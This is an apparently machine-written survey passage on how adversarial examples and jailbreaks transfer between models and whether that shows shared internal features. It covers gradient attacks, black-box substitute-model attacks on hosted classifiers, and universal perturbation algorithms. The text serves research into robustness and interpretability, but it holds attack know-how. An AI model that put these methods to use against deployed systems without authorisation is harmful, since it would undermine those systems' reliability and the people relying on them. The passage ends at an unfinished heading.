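# Transfer of adversarial examples and jailbreaks between models as evidence of shared features

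## What transfer between models is, and what it could show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person would not. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the standard example, in which an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda. After the pixels are changed in a pattern too faint for a person to see, the classifier labels it a gibbon with high confidence.

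Such inputs often *transfer*. An image altered to fool one neural network will often fool another with a different design or different training images, even though the second network wasn't used to make the alteration. Similarly, a jailbreak, meaning a text that makes a language model comply with a request it was trained to refuse, sometimes works on models that weren't used to develop it. Attackers can therefore develop an attack on a model they own and use it against one they cannot inspect. Researchers have also taken transfer as a sign that the models may have something in common inside. They have long disputed what the models share and whether it is inside them at all.

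### Terms and the basic attack

An attacker builds an adversarial example on the *source model* (called the surrogate in many papers), then tries it on another model, the *target model*. The *perturbation* is the difference between the altered input and the original, and the *perturbation budget*, usually written ε, is a cap on its size. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) lists three usual measures of size for images: the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the largest change to any single pixel. An *untargeted attack* aims for any wrong answer, while a *targeted attack* aims for a specific wrong answer that the attacker picks in advance.

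The *transfer rate* is the share of attacks built on the source model that also succeed on the target model. It is hard to interpret alone, because it rises with the allowed perturbation size and a poor target model makes many mistakes even without an attack, so one also needs the target's error rate under random noise of the same size. Targeted transfer is better evidence of a common cause than untargeted transfer, because two models choosing among a thousand labels can easily both misclassify a damaged image but will rarely both choose the attacker's intended label by chance.

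Most attacks use gradients. Training a network means computing how its loss (a number measuring its error) changes with each of its weights, then nudging the weights to lower the loss. An attacker runs the same calculation with the weights fixed and the pixels free, and nudges the pixels to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did it in a single step:

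η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, J the loss and η the perturbation. Each pixel's value changes by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one such step with ε = 0.25 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each and keeping the total change within the budget. A targeted attack takes steps that lower the loss on the chosen wrong label.

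### The first observations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples and reported their transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to each image that would produce a chosen wrong label, which was slower than the one-step method. They then fed the altered images to other networks.

The surprising test varied the training data. Two networks of different sizes learned from one half of the 60,000 MNIST training images. A third network, with the same layout as one of the first two, learned from the other half. The table gives each network's error rate on test images altered to fool one of the others. In the table, the size of an alteration is its root-mean-square change per pixel.

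| Size of perturbation | Source and target trained on the same half | Source and target trained on different halves | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.06 (the minimum that fools the source) | 6.25% and 26.2% | 5.1% to 8.2% | 2.2% to 2.6% |
| Stretched to 0.1, same direction | 96% and 98% | 22% to 50% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

The figures in the upper row are low because a minimal perturbation only just carries the image over the source model's boundary, which is often not enough to cross another model's. Enlarged perturbations transfer more often, but noise of the same size still has almost no effect, so the direction of the change is what carries over. The lower row also shows that the particular training images matter a lot. Networks that shared them were fooled by nearly all of each other's attacks, while networks that did not were fooled at most half the time.

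Training on disjoint halves of MNIST is a weaker condition than it sounds, because any regularity in how people write a 7 is present in both halves. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that networks have blind spots "connected to the data distribution in a non-obvious way", and their evidence from three small networks could support little more than that.

Their comparison of different designs shows why the noise baseline matters. One classifier was a linear model that they had deliberately weakened with extreme regularization (a penalty on large weights). It misclassified 21% of its training images even without any disturbance, so its error rates of 21% to 35% on attacks built on the other models are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear.

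### The universality hypothesis

Transfer between models became more significant once researchers began to reverse-engineer networks. In *Zoom In*, an essay on reverse-engineering vision networks, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They had found units that respond to curves, and others that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four well-known image networks of different design, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They also warned that correlated activity can mislead. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would respond to many of the same photographs, so a researcher who only correlated their activity would mistake them for one feature. They wanted a demonstration that the same features,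 and not just correlated ones, form in many models.

That work is laborious, and transfer looks like a shortcut. An attack exploits whatever the source model uses to tell classes apart, so if it also succeeds on another model, that model presumably uses the same things. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) explicitly argues that if some features are more universal than others, attacks that exploit them should transfer better, so better transfer is evidence that the features are more universal. However, hypotheses other than universality also predict transfer.

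The universality hypothesis remains unsettled. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), splits it in two. Weak universality holds that separately trained models arrive at the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, possibly encoded in different ways. Strong universality holds that their representations, the vectors of activations that a layer produces for an input, also converge. According to the survey, recurring circuits and attention patterns support the weak version. The strong version has less support, mostly from similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile.

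### Two meanings of "feature"

A good part of the argument over transfer comes from one word with two uses.

In the first use, a feature is any function from inputs to real numbers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines the term this way, and calls a feature useful if its value correlates with the correct label. One such function would measure how furry an image is. The definition doesn't refer to a network, so a feature in this sense is present in the data before anyone trains a model.

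In the second use, a feature belongs to a particular network. Olah and colleagues identify a network's features with directions in its activations, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Barez and colleagues allow shapes other than straight directions, but they also require that strengthening or suppressing the feature change the behaviour that goes with it.

The two uses of "feature" are easy to confuse because they overlap. Every direction in a layer defines a function of the input, which is how far the layer's activations lie along that direction when the network processes that input. The glossary of *Zoom In* calls a feature "a scalar function of the input". But a function of the input can affect a network's answer without having its own direction. The answer can depend on furriness, for example, even if no single direction stands for furriness, because the dependence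 may be spread over many small computations that only add up at the end. Ilyas and colleagues use both senses. They define features without reference to a network, then treat the features that a given deep network has learned as the activations of its last hidden layer.

So when one author writes that two models share features and another denies it, they may not disagree about any experiment.

### Three readings of transfer

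Transfer might show that two models compute similar functions, at least near the inputs tested. It might also show that they rely on the same regularities in their training data, or that they have the same internal features. Each claim is stronger than the one before it and needs more evidence.

**Similar functions.** Two linear classifiers are enough to see how transfer can come about. Each multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total (its score) is positive. Call the weight vectors w₁ and w₂. An attacker who knows only the first classifier takes a step of length e straight against w₁. The second classifier's score then falls by

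e × (length of w₂) × (cosine of the angle between w₁ and w₂)

Suppose e is 1, the length of w₂ is 2, and the second classifier gives an input a score of 1. If the cosine is 0.6, the score falls by 1.2 to −0.2, which changes the classifier's answer, so the attack transfers. If the cosine is 0.4, the score falls by only 0.8 to 0.2, and the answer doesn't change.

A cosine of 0.4 is still high in a space of 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, and a random step of length 1 would shift the score by roughly 0.07. The failed attack shifted the score more than ten times as far, and it would have succeeded with a step slightly longer than 1.25. Failure to transfer at one step length is therefore poor evidence that two models are unrelated.

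The formula also explains why attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other. The cosine is the same both ways, but weight lengths, margins and step sizes can differ. Szegedy and colleagues trained two linear classifiers that differed only in how strongly training penalized large weights. Attacks built on the more heavily penalized classifier fooled the other on 87.1% of images, compared with 5% for noise of the same size. Attacks built on the less penalized classifier fooled the other on 11.7%, barely above its ordinary error rate.

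Transfer is about the outputs models give for certain inputs, so it doesn't by itself show that they work the same way internally. Attacks transfer even between linear image classifiers, which have no hidden layers, only weights on the pixels. And if two deep networks computed exactly the same function, every attack on one would work on the other, however different their internals were.

Goodfellow and colleagues extended the linear account to deep networks. Near a given image, the gradient plays the role of the weight vector, so a perturbation can fool the target model if it is long enough and points roughly along that model's gradient. They conjectured that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they attacked a deep network on MNIST and passed the images to two shallow models: a linear classifier and a radial basis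 function network, which behaves much less linearly because it responds only near stored patterns. When the deep network and the shallow model both erred, the linear classifier gave the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network 54.3%. The linear classifier's higher agreement fits the conjecture. The 54.3% is harder to reconcile with it, because it is well above the 11% expected if the nine wrong digits were equally likely. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this agreement to a linear component in that network too, but granted that their account did not cover every shared mistake.

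*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raised a more direct objection to the idea that networks are simply too linear. A common type of network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of input space. The paper found that an image and its one-step adversarial version lie in different regions, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. This is strong evidence against the idea that networks are too linear, but weaker evidence against the account of transfer, which needs both models' scores to fall along the same direction, though not necessarily in a straight line.

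Transfer would favour this reading, but no stronger one, if it increased with the alignment of the models' gradients and persisted between models whose internals have little in common.

Models may compute similar functions because they learn from the same dataset statistics. Ilyas and colleagues argued that any two models are likely to learn the same *non-robust features*, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. An attack that reverses such a pattern will mislead every model that relies on it.

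If that is right, transfer should change when the data change and the network's design stays the same. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) offers a thought experiment in which two models learn from separate, independent parts of each input, so an attack crafted against one should not affect the other. The drop in transfer between models trained on different halves of MNIST is weak evidence for the same idea, since the halves differed in incidental details but shared the same regularities. Better evidence would be a perturbation that carried enough information about the label for a new model to learn from it.

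Testing whether two models share internal features requires looking inside the networks, and first deciding what counts as the same feature. Two training runs almost never produce matching neurons. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which compared runs of small language models, proposed that features are universal up to a rotation, meaning that the feature directions in two networks differ but match once one network's activation space is rotated to fit the other's. This standard is looser than requiring identical directions, but a pair of networks can still fail it.

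Once directions in the two models can be matched, the evidence should come from intervention. If the models share a feature, an attack built on the source model should push the target model's activations along the matching direction, and suppressing that direction should stop the attack from working on the target without hurting accuracy on ordinary images. The evidence would be stronger if transfer also rose and fell with changes to the networks' internals while the data stayed fixed.

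Training models on the same data does not guarantee that they will share features. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that small networks trained on identical data for addition modulo n (clock arithmetic) had learned entirely different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes that conclusion. It found equivalent geometry in the signals entering the neurons and argues that universality may be true. Both studies based their conclusions on the networks' activations. Because the task has only one correct function, the networks' answers could not have shown whether their circuits differed.

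## Transfer between different kinds of classifier

If transfer depended on two models having learned the same internal features, attacks should transfer poorly between models that work on different principles. Researchers began testing this kind of transfer early, mostly for security reasons.

### Networks, trees and hosted services

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained five kinds of classifier on MNIST digits. One was a neural network, and two were linear classifiers: logistic regression, which outputs probabilities, and a support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as it can from the nearest training examples. The fourth was a decision tree, a chain of tests that each compare one pixel with a threshold. The fifth was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the training images instead of learning from them and gives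 a new image the label of the stored images most similar to it.

Attacks transferred between these models at very uneven rates. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the images altered to fool logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. Depending on the source model, the tree's error rate on altered images ranged from 47.20% to 89.29%, and the neural network's from 0.82% to 38.27%. The comparison has no random-noise baseline, which matters most for the tree. The attack on the neural network shifted pixels by up to a quarter of their range, and a decision tree, which compares single pixels with thresholds, may well make mistakes after random shifts of that size too. The attacks also differed in strength, since the one on the tree changed images only about a tenth as much as the others did.

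In another experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 images. Attacks made on one logistic regression model fooled another more than 94% of the time, but between some pairs of neural networks the rate was only about 49%. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) argues that transfer depends on how well the two models' gradients align and on how much the source model's loss changes when it is trained on a different sample. A neural network's loss can change a lot, so an attack may exploit a peculiarity of one trained network that another lacks. This is less likely with logistic regression, so on this account a model with no hidden layers can be an excellent source of attacks.

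Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without using knowledge of their internals. They asked the hosted model to label 100 digits and trained a substitute model on the answers. They shifted each digit in a direction that would strongly change the substitute's output, asked for labels for the shifted copies, and retrained. Three such rounds, each doubling the number of digits, brought the total to 800 queries. Attacks built on a logistic regression substitute fooled Amazon's model on 96.19% of images and Google's on 88.94%. Amazon's model had misclassified about 8% of ordinary test digits.

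The result was alarming for security, but it is weak evidence about what models learn independently. The researchers had uploaded the MNIST training images to both services themselves, and they trained the substitute on the target's outputs. The substitute was therefore an approximate copy of the target's input-output function, which is enough for attacks to transfer.

### Targeted attacks on large networks

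In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested transfer between five large convolutional networks (networks that slide small learned filters across the image). They used ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger than MNIST's images and have 1,000 labels instead of ten. They took 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly and changed them by a root-mean-square amount of about 23 per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255. Untargeted attacks built on one network fooled the others on 61% to 95% of the images, while Gaussian noise of the same size caused errors on only 14% to 33%.

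Targeted attacks hardly transferred. They always produced the chosen label on the source network, but did so on another network for only 0% to 4% of images. Making the change to the image larger didn't help. Attacking four networks at once and testing on the fifth raised the rate to between 11% and 46%. The rate was higher for the three ResNet networks, each of which had two relatives among the four under attack. It was only 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet, the two unrelated networks.

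Liu and colleagues found that the average cosine between two networks' gradients was 0.01 to 0.04. They concluded that the gradients are orthogonal and that Goodfellow and colleagues' alignment explanation fails on ImageNet. That conclusion seems too strong. A photograph at the usual input size has about 150,000 pixel values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.002. The measured alignment was weak, but five to twenty times greater than this. The attacks were also very large. A change of 1.2 to 1.6 per pixel was enough to fool the source network on every image, but changes that small transferred at most 16% of the time. A change many times larger can transfer despite poor alignment.

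In the same study, when two networks both misclassified an attack built on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time. Some of this agreement occurs because all of these networks often label heavily altered photographs "jigsaw puzzle" or "prayer rug". But if VGG-16 and GoogLeNet chose independently, the frequencies of the most common wrong labels would produce only about 2% agreement, and the observed figure was 17%. The remaining agreement could come from shared internal features, or just as easily from the photographs, because some classes look alike and any competent classifier could confuse them.

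Targeted attacks failed to transfer because of the attack methods used in 2016. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested over a hundred methods on 1,000 images under the same conditions, mostly with a ResNet-50 as the source. The attacks changed no pixel by more than 16 out of 255, a smaller perturbation than Liu and colleagues used. The table gives success rates on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

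| Attack built on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, plain repeated gradient steps | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Untargeted, strongest method (OPS) | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |
| Targeted, a weak method (SU) | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| Targeted, strongest method on these targets (L2T) | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% |

All four methods succeeded on at least 99% of images on the source model. The strong ones compute gradients over many randomly transformed versions of the image or the model, so the perturbation cannot depend on details that matter to ResNet-50 in only one exact setting. The choice of method can therefore matter more than the pair of models, and can even change which target is easier to attack. With L2T, the targeted success rate was 80.5% on VGG-16 and 0.2% on a network adversarially trained to resist attacks,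 while with OPS the rates were 19.7% and 45.2%. This is a problem for any similarity score based on transfer, because a low rate may only mean that the attack was poor.

The untargeted figures may overstate transfer because the benchmark counts every misclassified image as a success and gives no noise baseline. On the adversarially trained network, nearly all the attacks that work directly on gradients scored between 40% and 50%, with the weakest at 39.7%, which suggests that most of those errors would have occurred without the attacks. Targeted rates largely avoid this problem.

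Wang and colleagues interpret their results in terms of shared features. They write that targeted attacks on a network's intermediate layers consistently transfer better than those on its final outputs, because intermediate features hold more information that different designs have in common. Their numbers are mixed. Against VGG-16, a method that maximizes the output score of the chosen label succeeded on 22.8% of images, while one that fine-tunes the perturbation in a middle layer succeeded on 11.5%. Another feature-level method, which mixes in the features of clean images, reached 54.2%, but L2T did better still by transforming only the input.

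### What a count of shared directions measures

The evidence so far concerns single perturbations. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues asked how many independent perturbations surround each image and how many of them two models share. They looked for sets of mutually orthogonal perturbations that each fool the source model.

Their method rests on a short piece of geometry. Suppose every perturbation in the set must raise the loss at least α times as fast as the gradient direction does, where α is between 0 and 1. In a space of d dimensions, the largest possible number of orthogonal directions that meet this condition is

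k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines between the gradient and a set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1. Each must be at least α², so there can be at most 1/α² directions. The maximum is reached when the gradient is spread evenly over all k directions, which is how Tramèr and colleagues constructed their perturbations.

For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the method found an average of 44.28 orthogonal perturbations that fooled the source, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. The perturbations had Euclidean length 5, or about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly. Random mixtures of them fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. Between two convolutional networks, the averages fell to 15.18 and 2.24, though random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

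Two models could share the 25 attack directions in the first result by having only one weighted sum of pixels in common, so the result does not establish that they share 25 features. Take a linear classifier, which has a single weight direction, and an image one unit away from its boundary. A perturbation of length 5 reaches the boundary if its cosine with the weight direction is at least 0.2, and the formula then allows exactly 25 orthogonal perturbations. All of them work because each has a small component along the weight direction. The number of perturbations measures how far the budget exceeds the distance to the boundary, and how nearly linear the model is over that range.

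### Overshooting the boundary

Tramèr and colleagues then measured the boundaries directly. From each test image, they moved along a straight line until the model's answer changed, and recorded the distance. They did this towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image from another class, and towards a random input. The gap between two models' boundaries in a given direction is the difference between the distances measured for the two models along the same line.

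For most pairs drawn from logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the first boundary. This held in all three directions, on MNIST and on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps labelled as malware or harmless. The main exception was adversarial directions computed on the support vector machine, which gave much larger gaps. Tramèr and colleagues attributed this to their implementation of that model.

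These distances explain why a perturbation that overshoots one boundary tends to cross the other. In one comparison, the source was an ordinary network and the target was an adversarially trained one. Along the adversarial direction, the source's boundary was 1.64 units from the image on average, and the gap between the two boundaries was 0.63. A perturbation of about 2.27 units would therefore typically cross both. Adversarial training had roughly doubled the gap, from 0.32, but the attack's perturbation was 5 units long, which was still typically enough to cross the target's boundary.

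These measurements support the view that transfer reflects similarity between the models' functions, because they concern only where the models' answers change. Two accurate models must both switch their answer somewhere between a 3 and a nearby 7, so their boundaries must be somewhat close in the direction of a test image from another class. The adversarial and random directions are more informative, because test accuracy constrains the models less there. The boundaries were farthest away in random directions, which is consistent with the weak effect of noise.

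### An attack with no source model

One can also build a perturbation without a source model. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average MNIST 3 and the average 7. They then shifted each 3 towards the 7s, and each 7 towards the 3s, by a length of 4 along this direction. Some of the resulting images faintly show the other digit, but a person still reads them correctly.

A linear classifier's accuracy on this two-way task fell from 98.2% to 39%. A quadratic classifier, which can also use products of pairs of pixels, fell from 99.3% to 51%, a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%. Tramèr and colleagues report no noise baseline for this test. Still, the linear classifier and the fully connected network did worse than guessing, which noise that only scrambled the digits would be unlikely to cause.

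Their explanation treats each model as a fixed set of features followed by a linear classifier. In a network, the layers before the last one compute the features. Shifting an image along the difference between the class averages in pixel space should fool the model under two conditions. First, the final weights must point at least partly along the difference between the class averages in feature space. Second, the shift must move the image's features mostly along that same feature-space direction. The features may be learned or fixed and may differ completely between models, as long as each set preserves the class-mean direction well enough. The theorem guarantees only that the attack will succeed with non-zero probability. The linear, quadratic and fully connected models met the second condition. The convolutional network did not, and it was also the hardest to fool.

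The method also works on all ten digits and on data other than images. With each pixel changed by at most 0.3, accuracy on the ten digits ranged from 2% for the linear model to 66% for the convolutional one. On DREBIN, a linear model and a neural network were both more than 94% accurate before the attack. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of an app's 1,000 yes-or-no attributes lowered the linear model's accuracy to 65% and the network's to 72%. In each case, a simple statistic of the dataset was enough to attack several kinds of model. So when an attack built on one of these models also works on another, both may simply be sensitive to that statistic.

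A second experiment removed transfer by changing the data. On unaltered images of 3s and 7s, attacks transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues then altered two pixels at the centre of every image so that they had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. Neither pixel alone carried information about the digit, so the linear model could not use them. The quadratic model relied on their product, which identified the digit perfectly.

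Both models remained easy to fool. Ordinary gradient attacks worked on the linear model, and changing whether the two pixels' signs matched worked on the quadratic one. Neither attack transferred, and fooling both models required combining the two perturbations. Attacks therefore don't have to transfer between two models that are accurate and fragile on the same task, because the models can learn from the same images and still rely on different regularities. The example is artificial, with a planted clue that one of the models could not represent, and it doesn't show how often real datasets contain anything similar.

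### Targets with hand-designed features

A target whose features were designed by a person is a harder test for the shared-feature reading. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) used histograms of oriented gradients, a standard way of describing images before deep learning. A fixed procedure converts the image to greyscale, measures the direction and strength of the edge at each pixel, divides the image into small cells and tallies the edge directions in each. Only the classifier that takes these tallies as input learns from data. The researchers built attacks on a VGG16 network with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing each pixel by at most 4 out of 255.

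Accuracy fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value, depending on the classifier and the histogram settings. AlexNet, a convolutional network attacked in the same way, lost 14.4%. Hsain and colleagues conclude that hand-designed features give no protection and that vulnerability is a basic property of image classification systems.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the study attacked the same images whose clean versions it had used to train the classifiers. Comparison with the study's cross-validation scores (accuracy on images held out from training) shows that some of the classifiers had largely memorized those images. The table shows accuracies for one histogram setting.

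| Classifier | Clean, held-out images | Clean training images | Attacked training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% |

The kernel support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries, had the largest relative drops in accuracy. But it was almost as accurate under attack as on clean images it had never seen, and the nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate under attack than on unseen clean images. Much of their loss may have occurred because the changed images no longer matched the copies they had memorized. Random noise might have had the same effect, but the study didn't test it. The linear support vector machine is better evidence because it had memorized almost nothing and still lost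 about a third of its accuracy. Without a noise control, though, we can't tell how much of that loss came from the perturbation's direction and how much from its size. The study also used only one source network and didn't repeat its runs.

Hsain and colleagues also emphasize that one large gradient step harmed these classifiers more than ten small ones did, though the small steps are far more effective against VGG16 itself. They suggest that the repeated steps exploit high-level features that are lost in the conversion to edge histograms. But AlexNet showed the same pattern, and so did most of the ordinary networks that Wang and colleagues attacked from ResNet-50. Overfitting to the source model explains the pattern regardless of how the target gets its features.

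Even if a properly controlled experiment confirmed the transfer, the two models could not share *learned* features in the full sense, since one of them learned only how to weight its edge histograms. A defender of universality could reply that vision networks also learn edge detectors, and that engineers chose edges for the same reason that training finds them, because edges are useful for telling objects apart. That is plausible, but it explains the transfer by properties of the images rather than of the networks. Supporting it would also require measuring whether the perturbation changes the edge-detecting units in VGG16 in the same way as it changes the histograms, which Hsain and colleagues did not do.

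*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) shows that attacks can transfer to neural networks without feature learning. It builds the attacks without training a network, using a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two inputs are and stands in for a very wide network. These attacks fooled real networks in the lazy regime, where training adjusts the weights so little that the network's features stay close to their random starting point. Features acquired in training are therefore very unlikely to be the cause. Most networks in practical use do change their features as they learn, so the result does not establish how much of the transfer between them happens without feature learning.

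## Universal perturbations, with and without data, training or a shared task

A *universal perturbation* is a single fixed pattern that fools a model on most of the images to which an attacker adds it, so it can't depend on something peculiar to one image, as an attack computed for a single photograph may. Researchers have made universal perturbations without using any images, and have used source networks trained for a different task from the target's. Each variation removes something that source and target models normally share, so seeing which attacks still work helps to narrow down why transfer occurs.

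### One perturbation for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a vector v, with one entry for each pixel value, that meets two conditions:

size of v ≤ ε

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here k(x) is the label the network gives to image x, ε is the perturbation budget, and δ is the share of images on which the attacker accepts failure. The *fooling rate* is the share of images whose label changes, including those whose original label was wrong, so it isn't the same as an error rate.

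Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with v = 0 and a set of training images.
2. Add v to the first image. If the network's label changes, go on to the next image.
3. If the label doesn't change, find the smallest further change that carries the image across a decision boundary, and add it to v.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the closest vector that doesn't.
5. Go through the whole set in this way, several times if necessary, until the fooling rate on the set is high enough.

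The method worked on all six ImageNet networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried, even though a correction made for one image can undo an earlier one. They used 10,000 training photographs, an average of ten per class, and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 10 on the scale of 0 to 255. The perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. Even with 500 training photographs, fewer than one per class, the fooling rate on GoogLeNet was above 30%. Perturbations this large, about 4% of the size of a typical image, are often slightly visible, according to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021).

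A universal perturbation with a Euclidean length of 2,000 (about 5 per pixel value) changed CaffeNet's label for 85% of images, while random vectors of the same length changed it for 10%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then tried each perturbation on the five networks it wasn't built on. Fooling rates ranged from 39.2% to 74.0% and averaged 52%. The four highest rates, all above 70%, were between networks of similar design, namely VGG-16 and VGG-19, and CaffeNet and VGG-F. Without these four rates, the average is 49%.

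Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, trained a network to produce universal perturbations from random numbers and found even better transfer on CIFAR-10. Perturbations made for VGG-19 produced an error rate of 66.6% on VGG-19 itself and raised ResNet-101's error rate from about 6% to 61.2%.

### Why one direction works on so many images

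An image's smallest adversarial perturbation meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces near that image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected these directions, called *normals*, for many photographs on CaffeNet. In a linear classifier with two classes, all the normals lie along one line. If CaffeNet's normals had pointed in unrelated directions, a universal perturbation would have needed to be about as long as the random noise that fools the network on most photographs. That length is roughly 20,000, ten times the length that was enough for the universal perturbation.

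To see how closely the normals were related, they put them in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much of the collection lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. The values fell much faster than they do for random vectors, so most of the normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images.

They tested this explanation with a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 directions. It changed the labels of nearly 38% of photographs not used to find the subspace, almost four times the rate for ordinary random vectors. This is good evidence that the subspace matters, but 38% is far below 85%, so the choice of direction within it also matters a lot. A survey by Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), also titled *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, treats the subspace as one of the main reasons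 universal perturbations exist.

It explains why one pattern works on many images in one network. The pattern would also work on a second network if the two networks' subspaces overlapped. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues didn't measure this overlap. Like the boundary distances in the previous section, it would have been evidence only that the networks compute similar functions.

Hidden layers also have sensitive directions. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a method that starts from a layer's Jacobian, a table of how strongly each activation responds to each pixel. Its leading singular vector is the small pixel pattern that changes the layer's activations the most. Universal perturbations built from such vectors reached relatively high fooling rates and needed only a few images.

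### The perturbation as a feature of one class

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded which label GoogLeNet gave to most images of each class after a universal perturbation was added. For most classes, it was one of a few *dominant labels*, although the algorithm doesn't target any particular label. The researchers suggested that these labels occupy large regions of image space.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, proposed another explanation, that the network responds to the perturbation itself as it would to an object. They gave VGG-19 a photograph, then a perturbation alone, then the sum of the two, and compared the logits (the network's raw scores for all 1,000 classes). For a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion", the logits for the sum closely followed those for the perturbation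 alone and had almost no correlation with those for the photograph. By contrast, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the pixel range left a correlation of 0.91 between the logits for the noisy photograph and those for the original.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a universal perturbation is a feature, and that the photographs act as noise around it. Untargeted universal perturbations showed this pattern less strongly, and perturbations made for a single image didn't show it. The logits for a single-image perturbation alone were only weakly related to those for the image and perturbation together, so these perturbations seem to work only in combination with their image.

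If the photographs are only a noisy background, unrelated ones should work as well. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by building targeted universal perturbations on photographs from other collections, and their results were comparable to those of methods that used the original training images. This supports their account of how universal perturbations work, but "feature" here means a pattern in the network's outputs. The experiment doesn't show which internal features respond to the perturbation, or whether another network has them.

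If networks share the features that respond to a universal "bird" pattern, that pattern should still make other networks answer "bird". Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, using a ResNet-18 trained on ten broad classes drawn from ImageNet. When magnified, their universal perturbations showed recognizable shapes, such as birds and the heads of dogs and cats, and the most recognizable patches were also the most effective. The perturbations often worked even after being shifted to one side. Perturbations made for a single image looked like noise, and shifting them by more than eight pixels reduced their success to 10%, the rate expected by chance.

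But the universal perturbations, whose patterns were recognizable, transferred worse than perturbations made for single images. For all ten classes, they produced the intended label less often on both a second ResNet-18 and a VGG-16.

Park and colleagues also measured how much a network can learn about the classes from the perturbations. They trained new networks on perturbed photographs whose labels matched the added perturbation but had nothing to do with the photographs' content. The new networks classified 74.5% of ordinary photographs correctly when each perturbation had been made for a single photograph, 57.1% when it had to work on two, 34.3% when it had to work on 16, and 23.2% when it was universal. Guessing would give 10%.

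The perturbations that transferred better therefore carried more information about the labels, even though they meant nothing to a human viewer. This fits the view that transfer comes from regularities in the dataset, and fits poorly with the idea that networks share mainly the features that people can recognize. However, universal perturbations are also weaker attacks, because one pattern has to work on every image. Park and colleagues allowed for this by counting only images that had fooled the source model, but a universal perturbation may still have fooled that model by a smaller margin.

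### Perturbations made without images

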